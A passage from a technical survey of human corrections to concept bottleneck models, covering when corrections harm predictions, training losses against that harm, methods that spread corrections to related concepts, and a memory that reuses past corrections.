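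Verghese and colleagues proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their proof uses a small example, shown here with illustrative numbers. C is a concept and U is a relevant factor that the concept set omits. They are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + 10·U, and g predicts C wrongly on 1% of inputs. The residual Z records whether U differs from the predicted concept (1 if it does, 0 if not), rather than U itself.

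f can recover U by comparing its two inputs. If the predicted concept and Z differ, U must be 1, and if they are equal, U must be 0. f then outputs the concept plus 10·U.

Take an input with C = 1 and U = 1, so Y = 11, and suppose that g wrongly predicts 0.

| | Concept | Residual | U recovered by f | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
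| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The corrected concept value is right, but f uses the concept to decode the residual, which was encoded with the wrong value. Correcting the concept therefore turns a right value of U into a wrong one. Over all inputs, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.00. For an error rate p and a factor b in place of 10, the average squared error increases by (b² − 1)·p, which grows without limit as b increases.

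This example meets the localisation condition exactly and nearly meets the sufficiency condition. Both sides of the localisation formula equal one bit. But the formula compares only amounts of information, and here the predicted concept's one bit helps to determine the concept and the meaning of the residual together. Sufficiency falls short by about 0.08 of a bit out of one, and the gap shrinks towards zero as g's mistakes become rarer.

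The theorem shows that a correction can make predictions worse, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Whether the example counts as worse also depends on the error measure. Both before and after the correction, f is wrong on the same 1% of inputs where g is wrong, so its error rate does not change, but its errors get larger. A doctor grading severity would care about this, but it would not affect the classification error that most papers on corrections report.

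The result also contradicts an earlier paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the theorem, less than it might seem to. He had written that no property of the concept representations can by itself guarantee that corrections help, because this also depends on f. He regarded benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. His example was a hybrid model trained with only the usual joint loss, which keeps concepts and residual separate but still responds badly to corrections.

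### Training against harm

A residual that stored U directly would remove the harm in the example, since f could then output C + 10·Z and be right after every correction. One way to steer a network towards such a residual is the endpoint loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed,

L_int = E[L(y, f(c, z))]

L_int is the ordinary task loss computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. It needs only one more run of f per training input, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%. Training a plain bottleneck with L_int approaches independent training as the weight on L_int grows without limit. Espinosa Zarlenga proved that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency under idealised assumptions, including that corrections overwrite the concept and leave the residual unchanged.

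L_int doesn't constrain what happens between no corrections and all of them, so Verghese and colleagues added a monotonic loss. For an input, let ℓ(S) be the task loss after correcting the set S. The monotonic loss is the average of

max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

over inputs and over steps that correct one more concept i. It is zero for a step that keeps the loss the same or lowers it. Because the number of possible steps is enormous, they sampled five for each training batch. For each step, they drew the number of concepts already corrected, then shuffled the concepts to decide which ones those were and which came next.

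They also blocked the monotonic loss from changing g's concept predictions. Otherwise, a network could reduce the loss by distorting the concepts, and in their artificial data the concept error did rise without the block. Only f and the part of the network that computes the residual therefore adapt to the loss.

The monotonic loss penalizes any correction that raises the prediction loss, even if the prediction is still no worse than before the first correction. In the arthritis example, correcting the spur lowers the prediction loss from 0.57 to 0.07, and then correcting narrowing raises it to 0.55. That is still below 0.57, but the monotonic loss penalizes the second step by 0.49. It is computed separately for each input, so a fall in prediction loss on one film cannot offset a rise on another. Unusual inputs such as the white-bellied black tern keep the monotonic loss above zero even for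 an ideal predictor.

Verghese and colleagues first tested the losses on artificial data with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 omitted ones, where they could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. With L_int alone, correcting all five concepts gave better predictions than correcting none, but some partial corrections still did harm. The monotonic loss alone was less effective than L_int when all five were corrected. Together, the two losses cut the worst harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. The harm from full correction and the share of harmful orders both rose with the weight of the omitted concepts in the label, but the worst harm from partial correction did not.

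### How large the harm was on birds

For the test on CUB, they made 80 sets of 50 concepts, chosen to vary in how incomplete they were. To score a set, they trained a linear classifier on the true concept values and divided the classifier's loss by the loss of one that used only the class frequencies. The scores ran from 0.60 to 0.86, so every set left much of the species identity unexplained. For each set, they trained three hybrid models on fixed image features from CLIP, one without the new losses, one with L_int and one with both. Each of the 240 models had 32 residual numbers. They then corrected the 50 concepts in 512 random orders, using the labels of the individual photographs.

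With L_int alone, endpoint harm fell from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction paths still passed through a harmful partial state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4% and the worst partial harm, averaged over models, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% without the new losses, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both. L_int increased the concepts' mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the monotonic loss lowered it to 0.146.

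The harm behind these percentages is tiny. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001, so a path with 49 partial states qualifies if just one of them exceeds that threshold. The loss here is −ln of the probability given to the right species. A rise of 0.0054 lowers that probability by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.700 to 0.696, and a rise of 0.0004 lowers it from 0.700 to 0.6997.

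In the models trained with L_int, replacing all 50 concepts with their true values improved the loss by only 0.0019, so these models rely mostly on the residual. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how large partial harm becomes in a model where corrections matter. Some of the harm may also come from noise in CUB's labels for individual photographs.

Even with an average this small, the predictions for a few photographs could have become much worse. If 1% of the photographs had a rise of 0.54 and the others did not change, the average would be 0.0054. For those photographs, the probability of the right species would fall by more than 40% of its value, which could easily change the decision. Verghese and colleagues do not report how many decisions the corrections made wrong.

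Incomplete concept sets were again associated with more harm. Verghese and colleagues attribute this to the dependence between the concepts and the residual. When the named concepts leave out much of what matters, f has to rely on the residual, and it may learn to combine the residual with g's predictions, including their mistakes. Correcting a concept then changes the concepts but not the residual. They acknowledge that users will follow some policy rather than correct concepts in random order, so training on random orders may prepare a model for states that differ from those users produce.

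### The dispute over leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing leakage, even though it can cause harm. He argues that no model without leakage can be accurate when the concepts are incomplete, and that removal is unnecessary because some models leak by design and still respond well to corrections. On a bird task with 22 concepts, CEMs, ProbCBMs and small hybrid models responded about as well as independently trained bottlenecks, or better. Other leaky models, including jointly trained bottlenecks that pass logits to f and hybrids with a large residual, hardly improved with corrections, but became responsive when trained with a heavily weighted L_int.

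He also trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss. During training, he wrote the true values of the 22 concepts into 22 chosen neurons of its second-to-last layer. After training, corrections to these neurons improved the network's accuracy, and the neurons predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. He hypothesizes that training tends to find simple solutions, and that the simplest one here is to represent each concept in the neuron where the corrections write it.

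To test whether leaky models use concepts differently from clean ones, he compared two linear task predictors, one from an independent bottleneck and one from a hybrid trained with L_int that had 500 residual numbers. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each predictor. The two lists shared 4.3 inputs on average, about as many as the lists from two independent bottlenecks with different random starts (4.5). When the hybrid was trained without L_int, its lists shared only 2.0 inputs with the independent bottleneck's. A hybrid trained with L_int therefore seems to use the concepts much as a clean model does, at least in its largest weights, but hundreds of small weights on the residual can still add up to a large effect.

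Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a network learn shortcuts and can make corrections unreliable when the inputs change, but he regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires a concept's number to predict the concept, but not to contain only the concept. In the extreme, one number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. Overwriting it then changes much more than the concept, and nobody can say what a correction means.

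They measured this by hiding some attributes from the model and training small classifiers to predict them, with and without access to the bottleneck. On MPI3D, a set of images with known factors such as object shape and position, the bottleneck of a standard CBM removed 28% of the uncertainty about hidden factors that mattered for the task, beyond what the concepts explained. The figure was 35% for an ordinary network and 43% for a CEM. The CBM also retained information on hidden factors that were irrelevant to the task.

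Their alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a training penalty that pulls each concept's logit towards +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Encoding anything else in the logit would move it away from these targets. Corrections usually set a logit to its 5th or 95th percentile, but they object that this choice rests on inverting the sigmoid, which ignores how often each logit value occurs. In a minimal CBM, a correction sets the logit to +3 or −3, and f has received values near these throughout training.

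On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on CUB, they found that correcting several concepts could raise a standard CBM's error, even when they corrected the least certain ones first. Minimal CBMs with a low or medium penalty improved the most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs where every model leaked little, all the methods performed about equally. This supports their claim that leakage causes the increase in error.

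The penalty lowers accuracy more when the concepts leave out more of the information needed to predict the label. On birds, accuracy was 77.4% with a medium penalty, against 77.6% for the standard CBM. On MPI3D, where the label depends heavily on a factor outside the concept set, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 92.7% with a low penalty, 46.0% with a medium one and 24.9% with a high one. Almudévar and colleagues say that this fall should not count against the method, because it shows that the model has stopped using information outside the concepts. That is reasonable if the purpose is to know exactly what the decision is based on, but a model that is right a quarter of the time is no use to someone who needs the right answer.

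Removing leakage is the safer choice when the true concepts nearly determine the label, because it loses little accuracy and makes corrections easier to understand. When they don't, the case for allowing leakage is stronger, because the model needs task-relevant information that the concepts miss. Almudévar and colleagues suggest putting that information in a separate variable, which would keep it out of the concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires the same separation. The theorem shows that separation is not enough, because f can still use a predicted concept to decode the residual. Such a model also needs training on corrected inputs and a direct test for harm.

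### A test before deployment

A team deploying a model can measure the harm from corrections directly on a few hundred held-out cases. Someone has to record the concept values for each case individually, because with per-class labels every correction gives the model information about the answer. The team then computes the model's decision with no corrections, with each set of concepts a user might plausibly check corrected, and with all concepts corrected.

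This takes little compute because only f has to run again. With ten knee concepts there are 175 ways to correct up to three of them. With the 28 bird groups there are 3,682, and running f for each of them on the 5,794 CUB test photographs takes about 11 minutes at the 0.03 milliseconds per run that Shin and colleagues measured. The team should also replay the order in which its own policy selects concepts to ask about, because how much a harmful set of concepts matters depends on how often the policy reaches it.

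For each set, the team separately reports how many wrong decisions the correction fixed and how many right ones it spoiled. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) notes that updates that lower a model's average error can still introduce new mistakes, and that researchers track these "negative flips" for this reason. If corrections spoil none of n right decisions, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of spoiled decisions is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 cases that the model decides correctly before correction.

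Harm is how much worse a model's predictions get after a correction, so a model can also show less harm because its uncorrected predictions were worse. This is another reason to compare each model with an ordinary network on the same cases.

The fix depends on the pattern. If correcting narrowing alone is harmful but correcting narrowing and spur together is not, the software can ask about both and recompute the decision only when it has both answers. If correcting every concept still makes the prediction worse, the team can check whether each concept's number still tracks its meaning and then retrain with L_int. If rounding g's predictions reduces accuracy as much as correcting them does, asking more questions will not help, and the model needs either more concepts or a separate place for the extra information now encoded in the probabilities. If neither true nor false values change the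 decisions, the team should not offer the corrections, because a clinician who edits the list would wrongly believe that she had changed the basis of the decision.

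## Carrying one correction over to related concepts and similar inputs

In a plain concept bottleneck model, a correction changes only the concept the person answered about. Suppose g misses the hooked beak of a gull in a blurred photograph, and a birdwatcher corrects it. Many birds with hooked beaks also have grey wings, and the blur that hid the beak probably made the wings hard to recognise too. But the model keeps its old prediction for the wings, so the birdwatcher has to correct them separately. Until then, f receives a mixture of true and predicted values that may not match any bird in the training data.

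Several methods use a correction to one concept to update the others. Another method stores corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs later.

### Two concepts that move together

The simplest remedy treats the logits of the concepts as correlated random variables. In this invented example, g gives the hooked beak a logit of −1 and grey wings a logit of −0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.38. Both logits have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The birdwatcher answers that the beak is hooked, and the software raises that logit from −1 to 2. If the two logits follow a joint normal distribution, the new mean for grey wings is

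−0.5 + 0.8 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.9

The probability of grey wings rises from 0.38 to 0.87, although nobody has answered a question about wings. The variance of the grey-wings logit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Suppose f computes a logit for "gull" as −3 + 2·hooked + 2·grey. The table shows the effect of the single answer with and without the update.

| Stage | Hooked beak | Grey wings | Probability of gull |
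|---|---|---|---|
| g's predictions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Beak corrected, wings unchanged | 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Beak corrected, wings updated | 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The plain model needs a second answer to recognise the gull, and the model with the update needs only one.

The more surprising the answer is, the further the second logit moves. If g had given the hooked beak a logit of 1.5, the same answer would have raised the logit for grey wings by only 0.4. This calculation uses the correlation that remains between the two features after g has processed the image, which can differ from their correlation across birds. In a sharp photograph where g recognises the wings easily, knowing the shape of the beak adds little information about their colour.

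### Predicting concepts from one another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts in a fixed order, each based on the values of the concepts before it. The model predicts a probability for the first concept, samples a yes or no from it, and uses the result to predict the second concept, and so on. It repeats this process many times and averages f's outputs.

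Suppose the model predicts a hooked beak first, with probability 0.27, and then predicts grey wings with probability 0.8 if the beak is hooked and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of grey wings is 0.36. If the birdwatcher confirms the hooked beak, this rises to 0.8 without any extra steps. If she instead confirms the grey wings, rerunning the sequence with that answer fixed does not change the beak's probability, because the model predicts the beak first. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of a hooked beak, 0.27 × 0.8 / 0.36 = 0.60. To get this value by sampling, the software has to give more weight to the sampled beak values that make grey wings more likely.

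Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that the autoregressive design raises accuracy but takes longer to run because it predicts concepts one at a time.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains an extra network that updates all the concepts whenever someone corrects one. Developers can train it together with the bottleneck or add it to a finished model, and can combine it with a learned policy for choosing questions. Each correction requires one run of this network as well as one run of f. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, its drawback is that it gives no explicit record of which concepts it treats as related. A developer can inspect and question an explicit correlation, such as 0.8, between two concepts.

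### Scoring whole combinations of concepts and labels

The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), which the robot benchmark included, links the concepts through the label. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train three networks that each output a number called an energy. The energy is low when the network's inputs fit together. One network compares the image with a label, another compares the image with each concept, and the last compares the concepts with a label. The total is

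E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c·E_concept(x, c) + λ_g·E_global(c, y)

The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), where E is its energy. When a person corrects some concepts, the software keeps those values fixed and compares the energies of every combination of the remaining concepts and the label. In the following invented example, the birdwatcher has confirmed a hooked beak, and only the wings and the species are still undecided.

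| Species | Grey wings | Energy | e^(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | yes | 1 | 0.368 | 0.64 |
| Gull | no | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |
| Cormorant | yes | 4 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Cormorant | no | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.68 for grey wings and 0.73 for a gull, so one answer updates both the concept and the label.

With the 112 bird concepts, a single correction leaves 200 × 2¹¹¹ combinations of label and concept values, far too many to list. Xu and colleagues therefore let these values vary continuously between 0 and 1, lower the energy with gradient descent, and round the result. The image encoder runs only once, but the three energy networks run forwards and backwards at every step, so a correction is slower than in a plain bottleneck.

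Even without corrections, the ECBM predicted all 112 concepts correctly on 71.3% of the CUB bird photographs, compared with 36.4% for a plain CBM and 39.6% for a CEM. Its accuracy on individual concepts was only about one point higher. Much of the gap on full concept lists is probably due to CUB's per-species labels, which let a model that links concepts to species fill in the whole list once it has identified the species. On CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with attributes, the ECBM got every concept right on 47.8% of the images, compared with 47.3% for ProbCBM and 38.1% for the plain CBM.

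The ECBM had higher concept accuracy than the other models on all three datasets, whatever share of the concepts the oracle corrected. But its task accuracy was lower than that of the plain CBM and of a CEM trained with random corrections. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottlenecks in those two models, which let even a few correct concepts greatly improve their decisions. They add that task accuracy was not their main aim.

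The ECBM ablation supports this explanation. The image-to-label network alone classified 82.5% of the birds correctly, while a version of the model without it reached 72.6%. The full model, at 81.2%, therefore seems to take much of its accuracy directly from the image, and correcting a concept doesn't change that part of the energy, as with the residual pathways described earlier. An ECBM is a reasonable choice for getting an accurate list of concepts, but a poor one when corrections have to change the decision.

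### A covariance matrix for the concepts

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) extends the two-concept calculation to any number of concepts. Its model, the SCBM, predicts a mean logit for each concept and a covariance matrix describing how each pair of logits varies together. For 112 concepts, the matrix has 6,328 distinct entries. The model can use one matrix for all images (a global covariance) or predict a new one for each image (an amortized covariance).

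The training loss has three parts. The first rewards concept predictions that match the labels. The second is the task loss on f's outputs, averaged over several random draws of the concepts. The third penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which encourages the network to keep only a few direct links between concepts.

When a person corrects a set S of concepts, the software gives them new logits η′ and updates the means of the rest:

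μ̄_rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (η′ − μ_S)

Here Σ_S,S is the part of the covariance matrix for the corrected concepts, and Σ_rest,S is the part that links them to the others. The inverse stops the update from counting the same evidence twice when the corrected concepts are correlated with each other. The software then draws yes/no values for the other concepts and averages f's outputs over the draws. The image encoder doesn't run again, so the added computation is a small matrix calculation and several runs of f.

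#### How far to move the corrected logit

A plain bottleneck that takes probabilities can set a confirmed concept to 1. With a covariance matrix, the size of the corrected logit also determines how much the correction changes the predictions for related concepts. Hoffmann and colleagues compare four rules for choosing that logit. The table applies three of them to the hooked beak and grey wings from the earlier example, using an extreme probability of 0.999 for the hard rule and a 95% region for the last.

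| Rule for the corrected concept | Its new logit | Grey wings: new logit | Grey wings: probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: a probability very close to 0 or 1 | 6.91 | 5.83 | 0.997 |
| Simple percentile: a probability of 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.66 | 0.93 |
| Confidence region | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.74 |

The remaining rule uses the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits that the model itself produced, as Koh and colleagues did.

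The confidence region rule comes from the SCBM. It picks the logits that best fit the person's answers, but only among values that the predicted distribution makes plausible. In the example, a 95% region allows the beak's logit to rise by at most 1.96 standard deviations, from −1 to 0.96. The rule also prevents a logit from moving away from the person's answer. It spreads answers cautiously, whereas the hard rule makes grey wings almost certain based on a correlation of 0.8.

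The hard rule usually gave the best or nearly the best task accuracy, but the confidence region rule often gave better concept accuracy, especially when each image had its own covariance.

#### Adding the covariance afterwards

Training an SCBM requires training the whole network. Hoffmann and colleagues' post-hoc version, the PSCBM, freezes a trained bottleneck, keeps its concept predictions as the means and trains only the part that predicts the covariance. Switching that part off restores the original model's predictions exactly. The researchers note that this could matter in healthcare, where a regulator may already have approved the original model.

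They tested it on CUB with the per-species labels. The last two columns of the table give the task accuracy under the hard rule, averaged over the whole intervention curve. The oracle corrects the most uncertain concepts first in the first of these columns, and corrects concepts in random order in the second. For "PSCBM, trained with corrections", they trained the covariance on images with 20% of the concepts corrected.

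| Model | Training time | Accuracy before corrections | Average, uncertain first | Average, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 7,204 s | 67.4% | 95.51% | 89.27% |
| SCBM, global | 8,134 s | 65.5% | 96.71% | 90.85% |
| SCBM, per image | 8,130 s | 68.6% | 96.46% | 92.34% |
| PSCBM, global | 740 s | 68.4% | 96.80% | 90.81% |
| PSCBM, per image | 670 s | 68.7% | 96.65% | 91.29% |
| PSCBM, global, trained with corrections | 14,084 s | 68.2% | 97.08% | 88.46% |

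The gains look small because they are averages over all 112 corrections, and every model is very accurate by the end of the curve. When uncertain concepts are corrected first, the global PSCBM gains 1.3 points. If that gain came entirely from the first 20 corrections, it would average about 7 points over them. Average concept accuracy in this order was 98.25% for the plain model, 98.59% for the PSCBM and 98.70% for the global SCBM.

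The fully trained SCBM also improved faster than the PSCBM after the first few corrections, which the average does not show. The PSCBM trained with corrections overtook the global SCBM only after about 20 corrections. It also took longer to train than an SCBM, so it lacks the main advantage of a post-hoc method. When concepts were corrected in random order, it did worse than the plain model.

All of these results come from one dataset with per-species labels. These labels tie the concepts together far more strictly than the features of real birds in photographs are tied, which favours any method that spreads corrections.

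### Deleting a concept and everything below it

Some concepts are related by meaning rather than correlation: if a picture contains no animal, it contains no dog. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses this relation in HypCBM, a model that needs no concept labels. A language model writes the concepts, and HyCoCLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, places them in a curved space. The volume of this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with distance from the root.

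General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and specific ones lie further out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and general concepts have wider cones. An image activates a concept if it lies inside the concept's cone or close enough to its edge. When a person deletes a concept, the software also deletes every concept within a widened version of its cone. This step requires no learning, and the software can work out in advance which concepts to delete along with each one, because this depends only on the concepts' names.

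The widening factor grows with the concept's distance from the centre. Uyterlinde and colleagues fitted it to 4,504 parent-child pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and obtained

8.62 × (distance − 0.09)

which gives about 1.8 at a distance of 0.3 and 2.7 at 0.4. True descendants therefore often lie well outside their parent's original cone, and a search this wide can also catch concepts that are merely similar.

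Their example shows both the benefit and the risk. The model had classified a photograph of a locker room as a server room. Deleting "electrical equipment" alone left the decision wrong, but carrying the deletion over to "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment" changed it to "locker room". However, technical equipment is not a kind of electrical equipment. Deleting "technical equipment" was harmless in a locker room, but in a photograph of a mechanic's workshop it could remove a concept that was there.

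Uyterlinde and colleagues measured the benefit on misclassified images by gradually suppressing a concept that was absent from the image but contributed strongly to the wrong decision. HypCBM changed to the correct class on 19% more images than a label-free CBM, a bottleneck that scores concepts by their similarity to the image. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the deletion, because HypCBM also computes its concept activations differently.

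When the researchers added WordNet's hierarchy to the label-free CBM, they found no measurable benefit. Only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet, and none of the concepts that contributed most to the decisions had children there. This suggests that a hierarchy has to cover the model's vocabulary to be useful. The researchers acknowledge that fine-grained tasks are also a poor match for the hierarchy, because bird species, for example, differ in features such as a spotted wing, which has no useful parent or child.

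### When the correlation fails for this bird

The update that helped with the gull can also make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the photograph shows a cormorant, which has a hooked beak and black wings, and g makes the same predictions as before. It misses the beak but correctly predicts that grey wings are unlikely. In the plain model, correcting the beak raises the probability of a gull to 0.44, and the decision stays right. With the update, the birdwatcher's correct answer about the beak also raises the probability of grey wings from 0.38 to 0.87, and the model wrongly decides that the bird is a gull.

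She can still answer about the wings, and her answer will override the update. But software that picks the most uncertain concept for her to check next is now less likely to pick the wings, because the mistaken update raised the probability of grey wings from 0.38 to 0.87. This lowered the entropy from 0.66, which is close to the maximum, to 0.39.

Whether such mistakes outweigh the benefit depends on how often the correlation holds. Among birds that have a hooked beak and for which g gives about the same output as for this one, let q be the share with grey wings. Raising the predicted probability of grey wings from 0.38 to 0.87 reduces the average log loss on that concept if q is above about 65%. If the model learned the correlation from photographs taken on a coast full of gulls and is used where cormorants are common, q may fall below that. Similarly, a model might learn from one clinic's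 patients that narrowing of the joint space comes with bone spurs. It would then wrongly predict a spur for any patient who has narrowing without one. A person's wrong answer would also spread to related concepts.

The published experiments give little direct evidence about how often carrying over a correction overwrites correct predictions when the usual relation between concepts fails. Hoffmann and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Uyterlinde and colleagues report averages over their test sets and don't report those cases separately. A direct test would need concept labels for each image. It would count how many correct concept predictions the update overwrote in images that follow the usual pattern and in images that break it.

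One result shows the damage indirectly. When Hoffmann and colleagues corrected concepts in random order with the simple percentile rule, the global SCBM's concept accuracy averaged 91.5% over the curve, down from 94.5% before any correction. The plain CBM averaged 96.6% with the same rule and order. Because the oracle's answers were all true, the updates must have turned many correct predictions about other concepts into wrong ones.

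The simple percentile rule probably caused much of this. Suppose g correctly gives the hooked beak a probability of 0.999 (a logit of 6.9), and the birdwatcher confirms it. The rule sets the probability to 0.95, which lowers the logit to 2.94. With a correlation of 0.8, this also lowers the logit for grey wings by 3.2, so the confirmation counts as evidence against the related concept. Correcting concepts in random order leads to many such confirmations, because g is usually right. Correcting uncertain concepts first avoids most of them, and with that order the same rule gave an average concept accuracy of 98.4%. The confidence region rule prevents the problem because it never moves a logit away from the person's answer.

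Harmful updates to the other concepts are also a possible reason why the ECBM lost accuracy after the first correction in the robot benchmark.

Developers can limit the harm by showing which other concepts a correction has changed, so that the person can reverse any change that looks wrong. They can also choose a cautious rule for setting the corrected logit, and compare the model's results with and without the update. The PSCBM makes this comparison easy because the update can be switched off.

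### Reusing a correction on later inputs

All of these methods discard the correction when the next image arrives. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduces the concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M), which keeps corrections by adding two linked memories to a trained bottleneck without changing its weights. The mistake memory stores the internal encoding, taken just before g's last layer, of each input the model got wrong. The intervention memory stores the concept values a person supplied for that input.

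The software measures the distance between a new input's encoding and the stored ones. If the nearest stored mistake lies within a threshold, the software copies its corrected values into the new input's concept vector and runs f. Otherwise, the model makes its usual prediction. The extra computation is a nearest-neighbour search, which approximate methods can do quickly even with millions of entries.

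The threshold controls the tradeoff between reusing more corrections and reusing some of them wrongly. Steinmann and colleagues fill the memory with simulated corrections from the validation set, then choose the largest threshold at which reuse does not lower task accuracy on the training set. Because accuracy is an average, reuse can still harm predictions on individual inputs.

#### How much reuse helped

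The researchers compared CB2M with the plain bottleneck and with a bottleneck fine-tuned on the data used to generate the corrections. In the digit tasks, the model predicts whether a digit is odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts. In one task, the training set contained only 5% of the usual number of nines. In another, the digits' colours misled the model during training, and the stored corrections came from images without that problem. The last row uses a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. The table gives task accuracy on the whole test set and on the inputs to which CB2M applied a stored correction.

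| Test | Plain, all inputs | Fine-tuned, all inputs | CB2M, all inputs | Plain, where CB2M acted | CB2M, where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 5.0% | 88.7% |
| Digits, few nines | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 22.5% | 93.7% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% | 20.1% | 85.9% |
| House numbers | 51.0% | – | 57.3% | 39.9% | 60.8% |

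When the memory acted, it usually replaced a wrong decision with a right one, but it acted rarely. It missed 87% of the model's mistakes on the birds, and 64% and 73% on the first two digit tasks. It applied a stored correction to only 0.8%, 1.1% and 3.2% of the inputs that the model had already classified correctly. Steinmann and colleagues chose this balance because they wanted reused corrections to be reliable.

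In the bird test, the team stored corrections for the original test photographs and then tested on copies altered with blur, noise, different colours or similar changes. The memory only had to match each copy to its original, so the result is weak evidence that a correction for one gull helps with another. The digit tests are better evidence because the stored corrections came from different images than the ones tested.

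CB2M could not reuse corrections on the ordinary handwritten digits, where the plain model was already 97.7% accurate, because the few remaining mistakes did not resemble one another. The method therefore suits models that make systematic errors, such as those caused by a rare class or a misleading colour. On the digit tasks with such errors, even a quarter of the stored corrections improved accuracy, while on the birds the gain grew roughly in line with the number of stored corrections.

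#### Finding inputs that need a person

The mistake memory can also flag inputs for a person to check before anyone has made a correction. It flags a new input as a likely mistake if at least k stored mistakes lie within the threshold distance. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with the usual approach of flagging an input when the probability of the most likely label is low. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random mistake as more likely to be wrong than a random correct decision.

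| Test | Label probability | Mistake memory |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| Birds, misleading colour patches in training | 77.4% | 85.1% |
| Digits, few nines | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 65.7% | 83.4% |
| Digits, ordinary | 93.3% | 64.6% |

The memory was clearly better when a misleading cue had made the model confidently wrong, because the stored mistakes came from a small set of images without that cue. It was far worse on the ordinary digits, where mistakes lay close to the decision boundary and label probabilities are a good guide. Combining the two methods matched or beat the better one on the first four tests.

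The team then corrected the concepts of the flagged birds, which achieved 75.5% of the largest possible gain in accuracy over the whole test set. Flagging by label probability achieved 70.1%, and random flagging achieved 34.3%. Correcting about ten of the 28 concept groups, chosen by expected change in the prediction, gave about 60% of the maximum improvement. Correcting more than 19 groups added little.

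#### What a stored correction leaves out

CB2M stores the person's answer but not the reason for it. A radiologist might delete a bone spur because it is an imaging artefact. If the next patient's film produces a similar encoding but shows a real spur, CB2M will copy "no spur" into that patient's concepts, and the radiologist, who hasn't seen that film, cannot object. The reuse is safe only if similar encodings mean that g has made the same mistake, and the house number test shows that this link can be weak. Even after the copied corrections, only 60.8% of those decisions were right, when guessing would get about half right.

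Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's answers are correct, and warn that a malicious user could store false ones that affect later decisions. An honest mistake would spread in the same way. They argue that wrong corrections are much easier to undo in the memory than after fine-tuning, because someone can inspect the stored corrections and delete them. However, fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on the altered birds and on the digits with misleading colours. Where retraining is practical, a team could use the memory for immediate fixes and later retrain the model on the corrections that have proved right.

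## Training a model to make good use of corrections

A corrected value, whether it comes from a person or from a memory of earlier cases, helps only if f responds well to it. Standard training does little to ensure this. In sequential and joint training, the task loss measures only the uncorrected decision, so a network that gets worse when corrected can have the same loss as one that gets better. Independent training never gives f the mixture of true and predicted values that it receives after two or three corrections.

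Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a jointly trained bottleneck that passes logits to f on a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, in 7 groups. The model classified 68.4% of the photographs correctly without corrections, 56.3% after an oracle corrected half of the groups, and 65.3% with all groups corrected. The results varied by about seven points between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the corrections clearly did not help.

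### Random corrections during training

The 2022 paper that introduced concept embedding models (CEMs) also introduced a remedy called RandInt. On each training input, each predicted concept probability has a fixed chance, usually 25%, of being replaced with the concept's true label. The rest of the training step stays the same, and f has to predict the task label from the partly corrected concepts.

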